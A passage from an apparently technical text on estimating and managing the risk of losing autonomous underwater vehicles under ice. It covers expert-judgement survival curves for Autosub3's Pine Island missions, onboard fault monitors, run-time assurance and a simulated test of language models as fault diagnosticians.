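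Griffiths and colleagues had earlier sorted Autosub's faults into those that would have caused its loss under ice and those that would not. Assigning a probability instead lets an expert express doubt, which is useful when the same fault might or might not cause a loss.

The published accounts differ on how many experts and faults there were. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) reports eight experts and 63 faults. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* (Brito and Griffiths, 2016) also reports 63 faults, but gives ten experts and nearly 2,000 judgements. Eight experts assessing 63 faults in four environments would make 2,016 judgements, so eight complete sets seem more likely. In the earlier paper on the campaign, Brito and Griffiths refer to ten independent experts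 but list results for eight. Their total of 67 faults includes four from later trials, and three of the centre's own experts assessed those four.

### How far the experts disagreed

The eight experts came from outside the centre and had between 1.5 and 20 years' experience with AUVs. Averaged over the 63 faults, their judgements varied widely:

| Environment | Lowest average for any expert | Highest average for any expert |
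|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 28% |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% |

Everyone agreed that the same fault is far more dangerous under an ice shelf than in open water, but their estimates of how dangerous differed by a factor of more than five.

The experts disagreed partly because they were picturing different situations. *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) discusses a network failure in coastal water. Some experts assumed that the vehicle would run aground on a beach, where a crew could collect it, and others that it would be smashed against rocks. They might have noticed this difference if they had talked to each other. Griffiths (2009), after applying the same method to 186 missions by REMUS vehicles, recommended letting a group of experts review the faults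 together instead of just averaging their answers. A discussion can also pull everyone towards the most confident person's view, so it would make sense to record the individual judgements first.

For Autosub3, the analysts sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and averaged the judgements within each group, weighting each judgement by the expert's stated confidence, from 1 to 5. If one expert gives 10% with a confidence of 4 and another gives 60% with a confidence of 1, the result is (4 × 10% + 1 × 60%) / 5, or 20%.

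The analysts classed only two of the eight experts as optimists for ice shelves. The labels were rather loose, because they depended on how often an expert chose low probabilities, not on the expert's average. One pessimist had an average of 7.2%, almost the lowest in the group, while one optimist had an average of 20%. When a recovery line came loose and jammed the propulsion motor, the optimists put the probability of loss under an ice shelf at 98%, higher than the pessimists' 83%.

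### From judgements to a survival curve

The next step is to convert judgements about single faults into the probability of surviving a given distance. Brito and colleagues adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for estimating how long patients or machines survive:

S(r) = ∏ (1 − P(eᵢ)/nᵢ), taken over all faults up to distance r

S(r) is the probability of surviving to distance r, and P(eᵢ) is the experts' probability that fault i would cause the loss of the vehicle. nᵢ is the number of events still "at risk", meaning those recorded at the same distance as event i or farther. A mission without faults is included as an event with P(eᵢ) = 0. In the ordinary Kaplan–Meier method, each P(eᵢ) is either 1, for a loss, or 0. The adaptation allows values in between, so engineers can use it for a vehicle that has not yet been lost.

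Take an imaginary vehicle with five missions and at most one fault on each:

| Distance | Event | P(eᵢ) | nᵢ | Factor | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | Network failure | 0.50 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 km | Mission ends without a fault | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 40 km | Rudder jams | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 80 km | GPS receiver fails | 0.01 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.806 |
| 120 km | Mission ends without a fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.806 |

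This vehicle has about a 19% chance of being lost on a 100 km mission under ice. The experts consider the rudder fault less dangerous than the network failure, but it lowers the estimated survival probability by the same proportion because fewer missions got as far as 40 km. The survival curve depends on very few missions at long distances, since only 8 of the 43 in Autosub3's log covered 100 km or more.

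In the optimistic model for ice shelves, Autosub3's survival probability fell by about 0.10 in the first 30 km and by about 0.02 in the next 70 km. A 60 km mission therefore had roughly a 90% chance of success. The chance of completing three such missions is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a 27% risk of loss. The published risk for the smallest set of missions, which also included three in open water, is 26%.

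### Bringing the estimates under the limit

All the estimates were too high, even those from the optimists:

| Scenario | Missions | Accepted probability of loss | Estimate, optimists to pessimists | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum, no fast ice | Three of 60 km in open water, three of 60 km under the ice shelf | 0.10 | 0.26–0.56 | 28 km |
| 2. Minimum, fast ice | Three of 120 km under fast ice, three of 120 km half under fast ice and half under the ice shelf | 0.17 | 0.40–0.81 | 33 km |
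| 3. Desirable, no sea ice | Scenario 1 and three of 120 km under the ice shelf | 0.20 | 0.53–0.86 | 43 km |
| 4. Desirable, fast ice | Scenario 2 and three of 180 km, with 60 km under fast ice and 120 km under the ice shelf | 0.23 | 0.64–0.96 | 48 km |

Brito and Griffiths describe two measures that brought the estimates within the limits. The engineers redesigned an actuator and removed from the data the faults of the mission on which it had failed. They also planned a monitoring distance, an initial stretch where the crew could still watch and recover the vehicle. Brito and Chang later wrote that the optimistic model informed the decision to deploy in 2009. The limits would have been much harder to meet with the pessimists' figures.

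#### The monitoring distance

The survival curve shows why a monitoring distance helps. If the vehicle has a 90% chance of surviving 30 km and an 88% chance of surviving 100 km, then once it has completed the first 30 km, its chance of completing the rest is 0.88/0.90, or about 98%. Most of the faults that would have caused its loss would have appeared by then, where the crew could deal with them. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk*, compare this to "burn-in", which means running equipment for a while under easy conditions before relying on it.

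The Kaplan–Meier curve drops in steps, so it often shows no benefit from a few extra kilometres of monitoring. To choose a monitoring distance, the engineers fitted a smooth Weibull curve, S(x) = exp(−(x/λ)ᵏ). The scale λ sets how far the vehicle tends to get, and the shape k sets how the risk changes with distance. The risk falls with each kilometre when k is below 1, but stays constant when k equals 1, so that a vehicle that has completed 48 km is no more likely to survive the next 100 km than one just leaving the ship. The case for a monitoring distance therefore depends on k being well below 1.

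Of the 43 missions in the log, 27 covered 20 km or less, and many were trials of a vehicle that the team had just repaired or modified. The vehicle's condition on those trials may explain some of the steep early drop. If so, the drop overstates both the danger of the first kilometres of a well-prepared mission and the benefit of watching the vehicle during them.

Monitoring in open water also does not address hazards that exist only under ice. All the missions in the log took place in open water, so the original estimates included no collisions with ice.

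#### The deleted faults

Almost three days into mission 402, the stern plane, a fin that controls the vehicle's pitch, stuck because its actuator flooded. The optimists estimated an 89% probability that this fault would cause the loss of the vehicle if it happened under an ice shelf. The engineers concluded that they fully understood the cause and had eliminated it with the new design.

However, mission 402 had five faults, and Brito and Griffiths write that the judgements for its "faults", in the plural, were removed from the database. In one of the other faults, the emergency release could not communicate with the depth control for 403 seconds, possibly as a side effect of trouble with the actuator or the motor. Another was poor electrical insulation in the propulsion motor, which a new fin actuator would not obviously fix. The pessimists put the probability of loss for these two faults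 at 76% and 73% respectively.

New parts can also bring new faults. A new design of actuator motor and gearbox, first used on the rudder during mission 415, overheated and seized, and the vehicle spent most of the mission circling at depth. One possible cause was a current limit set at ten times the correct value.

A less drastic approach is to reduce a fault's probability of loss according to how confident the engineers are in the repair:

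P(loss after repair) = P(loss) × (1 − P(repair works))

If the engineers are 90% sure of the new actuator, the 89% becomes 8.9%. Deleting the fault amounts to being 100% sure. Brito and Dawson compared experts' confidence in repairs with what happened on later Arctic missions by another AUV. They found that they needed both the experts' probability that a repair would work and the effort it required, measured in person-months, to predict whether the fault would recur.

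The assessment for Pine Island made another favourable assumption, that Autosub3 would first complete ten 5 km missions without a fault. The longest fault-free run in the published log is four missions. The assumption affects only the first 5 km of the curve, so it probably mattered less than the deleted faults.

### The collision on mission 431

When the ship reached Pine Island Bay, the bay was unusually free of sea ice. The team decided to carry out scenario 1 and then the rest of scenario 3. After a test in open water, Autosub3 completed three missions, travelling about 60 km under the ice on each.

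The next mission, 431, was planned to go 60 km under the ice. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* reports that the vehicle was following the underside of the ice when it rose into a crevasse and hit the side wall. It was about 55 km from open water. The collision damaged its nose, the plumbing of a water sensor and a connector for the acoustic telemetry, but the vehicle freed itself and navigated to the rendezvous.

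The team could easily repair the damage. It was harder to decide whether to send the vehicle back, because the campaign had just discovered a seabed ridge about 300 metres high that helps control how much warm water reaches the inner part of the glacier. Jenkins asked for two more missions to survey it, each with about 100 km under the ice.

Three of the centre's own experts assessed the new faults. They gave the collision a 58% probability of losing the vehicle, and a minor fault on mission 429 a probability of 1%. With these faults added, the Weibull curve for ice shelves became:

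S(x) = exp(−(x/3055)^0.5716)

The distance x is in kilometres. The curve gives a 91.1% chance of surviving 48 km and an 86.8% chance of surviving 100 km. The risk of loss between those two distances is therefore 1 − 0.868/0.911, or 4.7%. Over two such missions, the risk is 1 − 0.953², or 9%. These results match the roughly 5% and 9% that Brito and Griffiths report for "100km under shelf ice" with a monitoring distance of 48 km.

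But the calculation covers only 52 km of unmonitored travel. If the vehicle first travels 48 km in open water and then 100 km under the ice, the relevant risk is between 48 and 148 km, which is about 8% for one mission and 15% for two.

The monitoring distance may also have been shorter than 48 km. Jenkins and colleagues report that each run under the ice began with five hours in open water, during which the crew could follow the vehicle and order it to abort. At its usual speed of 1.7 metres per second, five hours is about 31 km. Mission 433, the first of the two additional missions, covered 157 km in total and went 55 km under the ice and back, leaving only 47 km of open water, including the return to the ship. The same curve gives quite different risks depending on what one assumes:

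| Part of the journey counted as unmonitored | Risk per mission | Risk for two missions |
|---|---|---|
| From 48 to 100 km, which matches the published estimate | 4.7% | 9% |
| From 48 to 148 km | 8% | 15% |
| From 31 to 131 km | 9% | 17% |
| From 0 to 100 km, with no monitoring | 13% | 25% |

Even 17% is below the 20% the director had accepted for the whole of scenario 3, so a corrected estimate might not have changed the decision, though it would have made it much closer.

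A rougher calculation gives a higher risk. Autosub3 had completed four missions under the ice, and the probabilities of loss that the experts assigned to the faults on those missions add up to 0.59. That averages about 15% per mission, or 27% for two missions. Four missions are a tiny sample, but they were the only ones in the record under ice, and the Weibull curve combines them with dozens of missions in open water.

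The new route was arguably the strongest argument for continuing. On mission 433, the vehicle was to navigate by the seabed instead of following the ice, and stay away from the grounding line, where the glacier meets the seabed. It would also turn around if the gap between seabed and ice became too small. The second mission would also navigate by the seabed. The new route made another collision of the same kind less likely, but the Weibull estimate does not account for it.

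The director authorised both missions. The repaired vehicle first completed a 27 km test in open water without a fault. On mission 433 it turned back where, according to Jenkins (2018), the rising seabed had narrowed the gap below the safe limit of 200 metres. Mission 434 surveyed the ridge from side to side, and on 31 January Autosub3 returned for the last time. It had covered 510 km under the ice in 94 hours.

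### What the vehicle's return does and does not confirm

Brito and Griffiths attribute the vehicle's survival to reliability gained through years of improvement. They may be right, but the vehicle's return is weak evidence of its reliability. Suppose someone had thought the campaign's risk of loss was equally likely to be 20% or 50%. After the vehicle came back, the probability of the lower figure would rise from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. If the two figures were 10% and 20%, that probability would rise only to 53%. By the formula for clean records in the previous section, six missions under ice without a loss rule out only loss rates above 39% per mission.

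The return counts against the most pessimistic estimates, which put the risk of loss in scenario 3 at 86% before the monitoring distance and the repairs were taken into account. But those two measures were meant to lower the risk, so the pessimists' judgements could still have been sound.

The collision is better evidence of the mission's risk than the vehicle's return. If the experts' 58% was about right, Autosub3 was more likely than not to be lost once it had hit the ice. The experts also knew it had escaped when they made that estimate, which may have made the accident seem less dangerous than it would have beforehand.

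The method's dependence on a few people is harder to remedy. Two optimists provided the ice-shelf judgements that helped to justify the campaign, and three people from the organisation that operated the vehicle assessed the collision. These three had 15 to 22 years' experience and knew the vehicle better than anyone outside the organisation, but they were also colleagues of the people who wanted to continue. An outside expert on call during the expedition could have given a second opinion the same day, because the question was short and the ship had contact with land.

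Despite these weaknesses, the procedure forced the team to find out which faults mattered most and address them. Its results can also be corrected, because anyone with the published curve can work out what the 9% leaves out, which would be impossible with a captain's feeling that the risk was acceptable.

### Testing optimists and pessimists on another vehicle

Brito and Chang tried to find out whether optimistic or pessimistic experts deserve more trust. They used Nereid-UI, a vehicle for exploring under ice that can work on its own or connected to the ship by a thin optical fibre. In 2012, before it had been in the water, five experts estimated the probability of each of 113 possible failures. The analysts combined these estimates in fault trees, diagrams of how small failures can add up to a large one. For a 20-hour mission under ice, the central estimate of the probability of loss was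 55% for the optimists and 91% for the pessimists. Assuming a constant risk per hour, these estimates correspond to 18% and 45% for a five-hour mission.

Nereid-UI then completed 16 dives between 2014 and 2016. According to Brito and Chang's slides, the optimists' figure implied 13 successes and the pessimists' 9, while the field data gave about 6. Only the optimists' prediction differed significantly from the field result. Brito and Chang conclude that operators should use the pessimistic model for early missions in an extreme environment.

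The slides define failure as losing the vehicle, but the same vehicle carried out all 16 dives, so it cannot have been lost on ten of them. The field figure must count something less serious, such as a fault or an aborted dive, which means the test compares predictions of vehicle loss with observations of lesser failures.

If survival is the outcome, the comparison favors the optimists instead. The 16 dives lasted about 55 hours in total. The vehicle had an 11% chance of surviving that long at the optimists' rate and about a 0.14% chance at the pessimists' rate, so its survival was roughly 80 times more probable on the optimists' view. This doesn't show that the optimists were right either, because the estimates were for travel under ice, and several dives were short tests of launching and recovering the vehicle. The available evidence doesn't settle which group was closer to the truth about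 the danger under ice.

It is still sensible to give the pessimists' figure more weight on a first mission. An owner who underestimates the risk may lose the vehicle, while one who overestimates it usually loses some data or has to run another round of trials.

### Adapting the judgements to other conditions

Asking a panel of experts about every fault takes a lot of time, and their answers apply only to the conditions they had in mind. For sea ice, they were asked to imagine ice between 0.3 and 2 metres thick covering half the surface, and a ship able to break through 2 metres. A team facing thicker ice with a weaker ship would need new answers.

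In their 2016 paper, Brito and Griffiths adapt experts' earlier judgements of faults using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a table of probabilities. The user enters the thickness of the ice, how much of the surface it covers, the class of the ship and the experts' original judgement of a fault. The network calculates how much the ice endangers the vehicle and how quickly the ship could come to help, then combines the two into a revised probability of loss. The engineers repeat this for each fault and put the results into the survival formula.

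For a fault that the experts thought had a 3 to 10% chance of losing the vehicle, the network assigns a 45% probability that this range is still right in the most severe ice, before accounting for the ship. It assigns 25% to a range of 10 to 20%, 20% to a range of 20 to 30%, and 10% to a range of 30 to 40%. Reporting this spread is more honest about the uncertainty than giving a single revised number.

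The paper's forecast for Autosub3 in 2009 used ice measurements from an earlier expedition to the Amundsen Sea, which includes Pine Island Bay. The ice measured there covered the whole surface and was mostly about 2 metres thick, so the ship would barely have moved and the estimated risk was much higher than in the reference case. But when the ship arrived in 2009, there was no sea ice. A team can update the network with the conditions it sees on arrival, but a risk forecast made months ahead can be no better than the ice forecast it uses.

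Brito and Griffiths tested the network for consistency with expert knowledge, not with what happened to vehicles. For example, they checked that thicker ice made the vehicle more vulnerable and that a ship slowed down in ice near the limit of its capability. None of the checks compared faults of different severity, so they missed at least one oddity in the published tables. In the mildest conditions, a fault rated at 10 to 20% most likely stays in that range, while a worse one, rated at 20 to 30%, most likely drops to between 1 and 3%, which makes the more dangerous fault appear safer.

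Other researchers have extended the modelling. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* (2019) analyses missions in the Antarctic using methods that handle vague judgements and factors that influence each other over time. Chen (2023) reviews the field and proposes further methods for quantifying mission risk and supporting decisions about it. The centre continued to consult experts, and in November 2014 it held a workshop on the risk of losing a newer vehicle, Autosub Long Range (Brito, 2015, *Reliability Case Notes No. 9. Autosub Long Range risk assessment report*).

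Software may be able to do some of this work. In *Subjective machines*, Brito (2022) trained machine-learning models to estimate the probability of loss from text and numbers. For open water and ice shelves, the resulting survival curves did not differ significantly from those based on expert judgement. A team without access to a panel could use such a model to get a first estimate within minutes. But the comparison shows only that the model can reproduce the experts' judgements, so if they underestimated the danger of a crevasse, its estimates will probably be too low as well.

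## Monitoring during the mission, and when it can replace checks before launch

A risk estimate helps an operator decide whether to launch, but it cannot save a vehicle that develops a fault during the mission. Runtime monitors on board might, as might brief status messages to an operator who may be able to send an order back. Engineers have to build and check both before launch, so monitoring does not always reduce the work needed beforehand.

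### Limit checks

The simplest runtime monitor compares measurements with fixed limits. Raanan (2015) describes checks on an AUV's pitch, rate of climb or descent, and stern plane angle. The engineers derived the checks from records of earlier missions and ran them on board Daphne, a long-range AUV, in Monterey Bay in early 2015. On deployments of more than 11 days, the checks distinguished normal flight from anomalies as they happened.

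Limit checks need little computing power, and an operator can read the whole list of limits. But a slow fault can stay within the limits for a long time. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) mentions two faults in long-range AUVs. In one, a battery slid forward and the vehicle pointed more than 30 degrees downwards, which almost any limit would catch. In the other, the vehicle's balance drifted by 0.06 degrees an hour, so a check with a 5-degree limit would take more than three days to raise an alarm.

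A tighter limit catches faults sooner but raises more false alarms. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, tested a small vehicle in a lake. Its alarm was set to go off when the vehicle was more than 3 metres from its planned route for five readings in a row. With the lower rudder missing, the vehicle could not follow the first turn, which set off the alarm. With all its rudders, it completed the route without an alarm, but at one point it was 2.8 metres off course. Its GPS receiver was accurate only to within 10 metres.

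The researchers made one run in each condition. After a single run without a false alarm, the formula for clean records still allows a chance of a false alarm of up to 95% per run. They also planned the first turn to expose the fault, giving it a radius of 4 metres when they knew the damaged vehicle needed about 10. On a long straight leg, the same fault might go unnoticed until the vehicle had to turn for home.

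Requiring several readings in a row to cross the limit filters out random noise. If each reading has a 1% chance of crossing the limit by accident, and the readings are independent, five in a row will do so once in 10 billion times. But errors are often not independent, because a steady current or a drifting position estimate pushes all five readings the same way.

Long missions also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor that runs an independent check every second runs 86,400 in 24 hours. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% for the whole day, the chance per check has to be below about 1 in 1.7 million. An operator should therefore ask how many false alarms to expect per mission, because even a very low rate per check can produce enough false alarms to ruin most dives.

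### Diagnosing the fault

A limit check can show that a vehicle is too deep, but not why. The cause matters because a vehicle with a jammed fin may need a different response from one taking on water.

One method of diagnosis compares how the vehicle moves with how it ought to move. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes*, do this in four steps:

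1. A physical model predicts the vehicle's motion from the commands sent to its thrusters.
2. The software estimates what extra force would explain the difference between the predicted and the actual motion.
3. Some extra force is normal, because the physical model simplifies how water flows around the vehicle. A statistical model trained on fault-free runs predicts this part, and the software subtracts it.
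4. If the remaining force over the last three seconds fits a weak thruster much better than a healthy vehicle, the software names the thruster and estimates how much thrust it has lost.

They tested the method on a vehicle with seven thrusters in a tank of about 6 by 4 metres. When a thruster failed completely, the software detected it after about two seconds. It identified the right thruster in all five runs with a fault, including two in which the thruster had lost only part of its power. Without the third step, the software raised alarms about several thrusters before any fault occurred. These false alarms were about as large as the real ones, so a higher threshold would hardly have helped.

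The software detected the fault in all five runs, but with so few runs the upper bound on the chance of missing a fault is still 45%. The tests also assumed that only one thruster fails at a time and that there is no significant current. Under an ice shelf, a current absent from the statistical model's data could look like a failing thruster. The software ran on a powerful desktop computer connected by cable, and an AUV would have to carry and power equivalent hardware on board.

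Other researchers train software to sort sensor data into known kinds of fault. One widely used dataset comes from Haizhe, a small AUV built at Zhejiang University. According to *A New Incremental Learning Method Based on Rainbow Memory*, the dataset covers five states: normal operation, a failed depth sensor, extra load, and minor or severe propeller damage. Each trial had a single fault. A high score on these data means that the software can tell the five states apart. Software that can output only those five states will misclassify a flooded actuator.

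#### Language models as diagnosticians

Halba and colleagues study faults that nobody foresaw. In their design, ordinary software controls the vehicle and limit checks raise the alarm. A language model receives the sensor data only after an alarm, then lists likely causes and writes a new mission plan. The researchers tested four models in 480 simulated trials of one fault, a weight that slips forward. The right decision was to continue after a slip of 5 millimetres, because the fins could still control the vehicle, and to abort after a slip of 5 centimetres, because they could not.

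| Model | Needless aborts after a small slip (level / descending) | Failures to abort after a large slip (level / descending) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% / 10% | 0% / 67% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 47% / 73% | 7% / 20% |
| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 97% / 93% | 3% / 17% |
| gemma4:12b | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Gemma aborted every time, so it caught every dangerous fault, but its answer carried no information. GPT-5.5 made the right decision most often, in 79% of cases, but it failed to abort in two thirds of the dangerous descents. A diving vehicle should point downwards, which partly hid the fault. GPT-5.5 also runs in a data centre that a vehicle under ice cannot reach. The other three models are small enough to run on a local machine, and the best of them was right in 63% of cases.

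A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a correct decision. GPT-5.5 put the slipped weight among its three most likely causes in 85 to 90% of trials. Nemotron did so in 60 to 78%, more often than the other small models, but it aborted almost regardless of how serious the fault was. Halba and colleagues conclude that developers should test diagnosis and decision-making separately and have fixed software check any critical decision.

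The models were also slow, typically taking from about 45 seconds to more than four minutes to answer. At the simulated cruising speed of 1.13 metres per second, a vehicle travels 50 to 280 metres in that time, which is too far when it is following the ice at a distance of 20 to 80 metres. Halba and colleagues recommend that the ordinary control software put the vehicle in a safe state while the model works.

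### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned component can go wrong while every measurement stays within its limits. For example, a network that finds obstacles in sonar images may report open water in front of a kind of ice it has never encountered. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor for such components. Their own experiment concerns aircraft that find the runway by camera, but the distinction works equally well for sonar under ice:

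| What the monitor checks | Example under ice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle is within its operating limits | The vehicle is closer to the ice than the designers intended | Errors in ordinary conditions |
| Whether the input resembles the training data | The sonar image has a texture that no training image had | Errors on images that look familiar |
| Whether the component shows signs of failing | An obstacle appears and disappears between successive images | Steady, confident mistakes |

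Measuring how unfamiliar an input is gives only a rough indication of whether the component will fail. As Dario and colleagues point out, a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign. A car may be on the roads its designers intended, but if only a few training images showed the sign, the network may not have learned it. Likewise, an AUV could be within its depth and distance limits and still meet a ridge shape that few training images showed.

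Even a low false alarm rate can cause needless aborts when a monitor runs often. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports that, for an autonomous surface vessel, the best version of its monitor raised false alarms on 4% of normal data when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar data. If a vehicle aborted at the first alarm, and the samples were independent, it would have a 34% chance of aborting needlessly within ten normal samples. These rates also concern unfamiliar data, which is not the same as danger. The monitor's alarms may be more useful as a reason to slow down or keep farther from the ice than as a reason to end the mission.

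### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex design connects detection with a response. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that normally steers, although nobody has shown it to be safe. A safety monitor checks whether that controller may keep steering, and if not, a simple safe controller takes over. The verified stopping rule around a learned component, discussed with software verification, is one use of this design. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to work by Sha in 2001 and cites later uses in aircraft and spacecraft.

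The standards organisation ASTM calls this approach run-time assurance and has published rules for it in aviation. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies to any "complex function" not developed to accepted aviation standards, including learned components. In one example, from the F-16 fighter, the complex function is the pilot. The pilot flies freely until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then takes over, pulls the aircraft clear and hands back control.

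#### When to switch

The standard distinguishes the boundary that the vehicle must never cross from the threshold that triggers the backup. The threshold has to come earlier because detection, switching and recovery all take time. For example, an AUV that must stay at least 10 metres below the ice might be rising at 0.5 metres per second. If the monitor needs 4 seconds to detect the problem and switch controllers, and the backup needs up to 8 more to stop the rise, the AUV could rise another 6 metres. The threshold therefore has to be at least 16 metres below the ice.

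A larger margin is safer in this respect, but it triggers the backup more often and keeps the vehicle away from the ice it came to study. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent "chattering", where control keeps switching back and forth. Siil's design for an AUV avoids chattering by making the override permanent. It adds a "resilience module" that monitors the mission, gives warnings, makes small corrections and overrides the vehicle's autonomy only as a last resort. The warnings and corrections give a brief disturbance time to pass, which matters because a false alarm at the last stage ends the mission.

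#### Where the protection holds

Under the ASTM standard, the system protects an aircraft only where two sets of conditions overlap:

protected conditions = (conditions in which some monitor can detect the problem) ∩ (conditions in which some backup can deal with it)

The designer has to work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect a fault and those in which the backup works, and ensure that the system is used only where the two overlap. Ran's navigation fault shows how small the overlap can be. A monitor could have detected the lost echo almost anywhere, but a backup that followed the seabed would have worked only near the bottom.

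Engineers can enlarge the overlap by improving the backup. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that a Simplex design can give the unproven controller only as much freedom as the certified reach of its backup allows. They therefore give a mobile robot several backup controllers and choose between them according to the situation. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation steered it.

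### Safe responses in open water and under ice

Responses that are nearly always safe in open water can be useless or dangerous under an ice shelf:

| Response | In open water | Under an ice shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a weight and float up | The vehicle reaches the surface, where a crew can find it | The vehicle ends up pressed against the ice |
| Stop and wait | The operator may have time to send instructions | No instructions come, and the battery runs down |
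| Go back the way it came | Usually unnecessary | The route is known to be passable, but the vehicle needs working propulsion, navigation and enough energy |
| Descend towards the seabed | Adds pressure and delays recovery | May restore navigation, but the position error grows on the way down |
| Continue slowly with wider turns | Saves some of the mission | May get a damaged vehicle home, if it can still steer |

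Even studies of vehicles that are out of contact can assume an open surface. Halba and colleagues give under-ice missions as a reason for their work, yet the correct response to the large slip in their study was to drop a weight to surface. For a dive under ice, they would need a different response and would have to test the models' decisions again.

In the lake trial by Chen and colleagues, the vehicle responded to an alarm without depending on the surface. A language model widened the planned turns from 4 to 12 metres and halved the speed to 1 knot. Before the vehicle carried out the new plan, a conventional program confirmed that the plan stayed inside the lake's boundary, respected the speed limits and had no turn tighter than 10 metres. The vehicle then completed its route.

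That last check depended on knowing how tightly the vehicle could turn with a missing rudder. Chen and colleagues had an estimate for this damage. After an unexpected fault, there may be no such estimate, and the program could approve a turn that the vehicle cannot make. The trial also did not show that the vehicle could recover alone, because the language model and the other decision software ran on shore and communicated with the vehicle over a mobile phone network.

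Autosub3's programmed turn-back worked under real ice on mission 433, but the vehicle was healthy and the hazard was external. After an internal fault, a vehicle may need the failed part to get home. If its motor is dead, it cannot go back the way it came, however early the monitor detects the problem. Engineers can improve its chances by reserving resources for the safe response, such as a second thruster or energy that the mission may not use.

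### What a few bytes can tell an operator

When a link does exist, even a slow one can carry useful information. An illustrative status message of 16 bytes might contain:

| Content | Size | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 6 bytes | Where the vehicle estimates it is, to within a few metres if the estimate is right |
| Depth and distance to the ice | 4 bytes | Whether it is following the planned profile |
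| Remaining energy | 1 byte | Whether it can still finish and return |
| Current leg of the mission | 1 byte | Whether it is on schedule |
| Estimated position error | 1 byte | Whether its navigation is getting worse |
| Sixteen warning flags | 2 bytes | Which onboard monitors have raised an alarm |
| Error check | 1 byte | Whether the message arrived intact |

At 80 bits per second, the slowest rate of the AUV modem described earlier, the message takes 1.6 seconds to send. If the vehicle sends one every five minutes and moves at 1.7 metres per second, it travels about 500 metres between messages. The operator can follow gradual changes, such as a battery that is draining too fast, but cannot prevent a collision.

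The warning flags show only what the onboard monitors have found, so if a monitor misses a fault, its flag stays clear and the operator is falsely reassured. Comparing raw measurements with each other can help the operator notice such a fault. In October 2022, the pilots of Franklin, an underwater glider, noticed that it was climbing unusually slowly although its buoyancy pump was near its limit. They suspected that it had hit something or that remoras, fish that cling to larger animals, had attached to it.

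Yang, Lembke and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm in *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets*. A glider is an AUV that moves slowly by changing its buoyancy. It usually surfaces every four hours and sends data by satellite. The algorithm estimates the glider's speed through the water from its track and heading, and raises an alarm if the speed leaves the normal range. It also compares its estimate of the current with the glider's own, so that a strong current is not mistaken for a fault.

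Sparse data delayed the alarm by seven hours on one mission. The glider stores about 3,000 variables roughly once a second, but its messages may contain fewer than 30 of these, at intervals of 18 seconds to half an hour and often only for every third or fourth dive. When the algorithm used the full record from a glider called USF-Sam, it put the start of a problem at about 20:00 on 11 March 2023. With only the data sent during the mission, the alarm came at about 03:00 the next morning. At 0.25 metres per second, a glider covers more than 6 kilometres in seven hours.

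A brief event can also happen between messages. In November 2021, another glider suddenly rolled 47 degrees to one side and was almost level again within four minutes. It kept a slight tilt for the rest of the mission, and after recovery the team found a bent wing and what looked like shark tooth marks. A message hours later could have shown the tilt, but probably not its cause. In *Anomaly detection and fault diagnostics for underwater gliders using deep learning*, Wu, Harris and colleagues (2022) also identify thinned-out, periodic data as the main difficulty in diagnosing gliders from shore.

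Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four glider deployments that each had a known problem. The tests provide good evidence that it can find problems, but hardly any about how often it would give pilots false alarms about a healthy glider.

#### What silence means

Operators sometimes have to interpret a message that does not arrive. Suppose that 30% of messages from a healthy AUV get lost on the way, that the losses are independent, and that the vehicle has a 0.1% chance of failing completely in any 15 minutes. If three messages in a row are missing, the chance that the vehicle has failed is:

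0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3³) ≈ 3.6%

The silence has made a failure 36 times more likely, but a failure is still improbable. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because a layer of dense water or a ridge can block many messages in a row. An operator who sent an abort order after every such silence would end many good missions.

#### What the operator can still do

A glider pilot can act each time the glider surfaces, for instance by sending it to shallower water or towards a recovery boat. The operator of an AUV within acoustic range can end the mission early, skip a leg or move the meeting point. Even when orders no longer reach the vehicle, the operator can act on its last message by bringing the ship closer, preparing the recovery crew or keeping a second vehicle on deck. A search team can also start from the last reported position.

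Monitoring stops once a vehicle under an ice shelf is beyond acoustic range. Status messages can therefore replace some checks before launch for a glider in the open ocean, but for a dive under ice they can do so only for the monitoring distance at the start.

### When monitoring can replace work before launch

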